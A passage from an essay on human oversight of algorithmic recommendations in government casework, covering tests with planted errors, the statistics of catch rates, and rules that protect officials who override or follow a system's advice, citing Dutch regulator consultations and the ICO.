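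A caseworker who misses most errors will nearly always fail the shorter test, but one who catches 80% of them will also fail it 12% of the time. If the agency acted only after two failures in a row, it would wrongly single out about 1.5% of these good caseworkers, but it would not act on about 11% of the weak ones, who would pass at least one of the two tests. The calculation assumes that all the errors are equally easy to spot and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another. In reality, a caseworker could miss several in a bad week.

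The test works better for a whole office. If 50 caseworkers each receive ten planted errors, the agency can estimate their combined catch rate to within about four or five percentage points. It can then compare offices with and without a symmetric duty to see whether the duty improves the catch rate.

A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the agency must also check how often he rejects recommendations that it knows to be right. It must also intercept every planted error before it affects anyone, which is easiest if the planted cases involve invented people. The agency would have to test a minister in an exercise, because nobody should plant a false name on a live sanctions list.

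Mitchell and colleagues think a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems wise, because staff who expected punishment would focus on spotting the planted cases.

### Who has to change the blame

These checks would make wrong adoptions easier to find, but they would not protect an official who overrides a recommendation that turns out to be right. To protect him, the agency needs a rule such as one stating that an official who records a fact from the file that reasonably supports an override commits no disciplinary fault if the recommendation later proves correct. If the rule halved the blame he expects for a wrong override, from 10 to 5 in the earlier model, he would override recommendations that he thinks have less than a 44% chance of being right, rather than only those below 29%.

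A line manager can't make this promise alone, since his own superiors may judge him by the number of cases his team closes. The head of the department has to make it, and it has to cover appraisals and promotion as well as formal discipline. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* quotes a warning from the regulator's draft that an assessor may have formal authority to go against the algorithm but meet obstacles when she tries. The ICO has advised organisations to give staff the authority, incentives and support to override. Targets should count an override as a finished case and allow for the time it took. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny altogether.

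An official who follows a recommendation that proves wrong should have the same protection, provided that his reason holds up when checked against the file. Giving a copied or false reason should be a fault whether he followed the system or overrode it, and a worse fault than an honest mistake.

The people who chose the tool and set the workload should be more accountable than the caseworker. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that several respondents to the regulator's consultation on its draft warned against moving accountability onto individual assessors when wider organisational choices cause the errors. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly argue that the lender remains accountable for the reviewer with 300 proposals a day, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. If 50 caseworkers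 all miss the same planted error, their department should look first at the screen, the training and the caseload. One way to make it do so is to have the department's most senior official publish the catch rate every year and explain it to Parliament.

If a minister overrides an AI warning and an attack follows, newspapers will ask why he ignored it, and no disciplinary code or departmental rule can prevent that. His best protection is to have written down his reasons at the time, in a document that a parliamentary committee can read, in private if necessary. Like a ministerial direction on spending, the document would establish who was responsible before the outcome was known, whether he followed the recommendation or overrode it.

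Staff will believe in the protection only if they see it work. An agency could compare the appraisals and promotions of caseworkers who catch similar shares of planted errors but override at different rates. If those who override more often get worse appraisals or fewer promotions, the rule is not protecting them.
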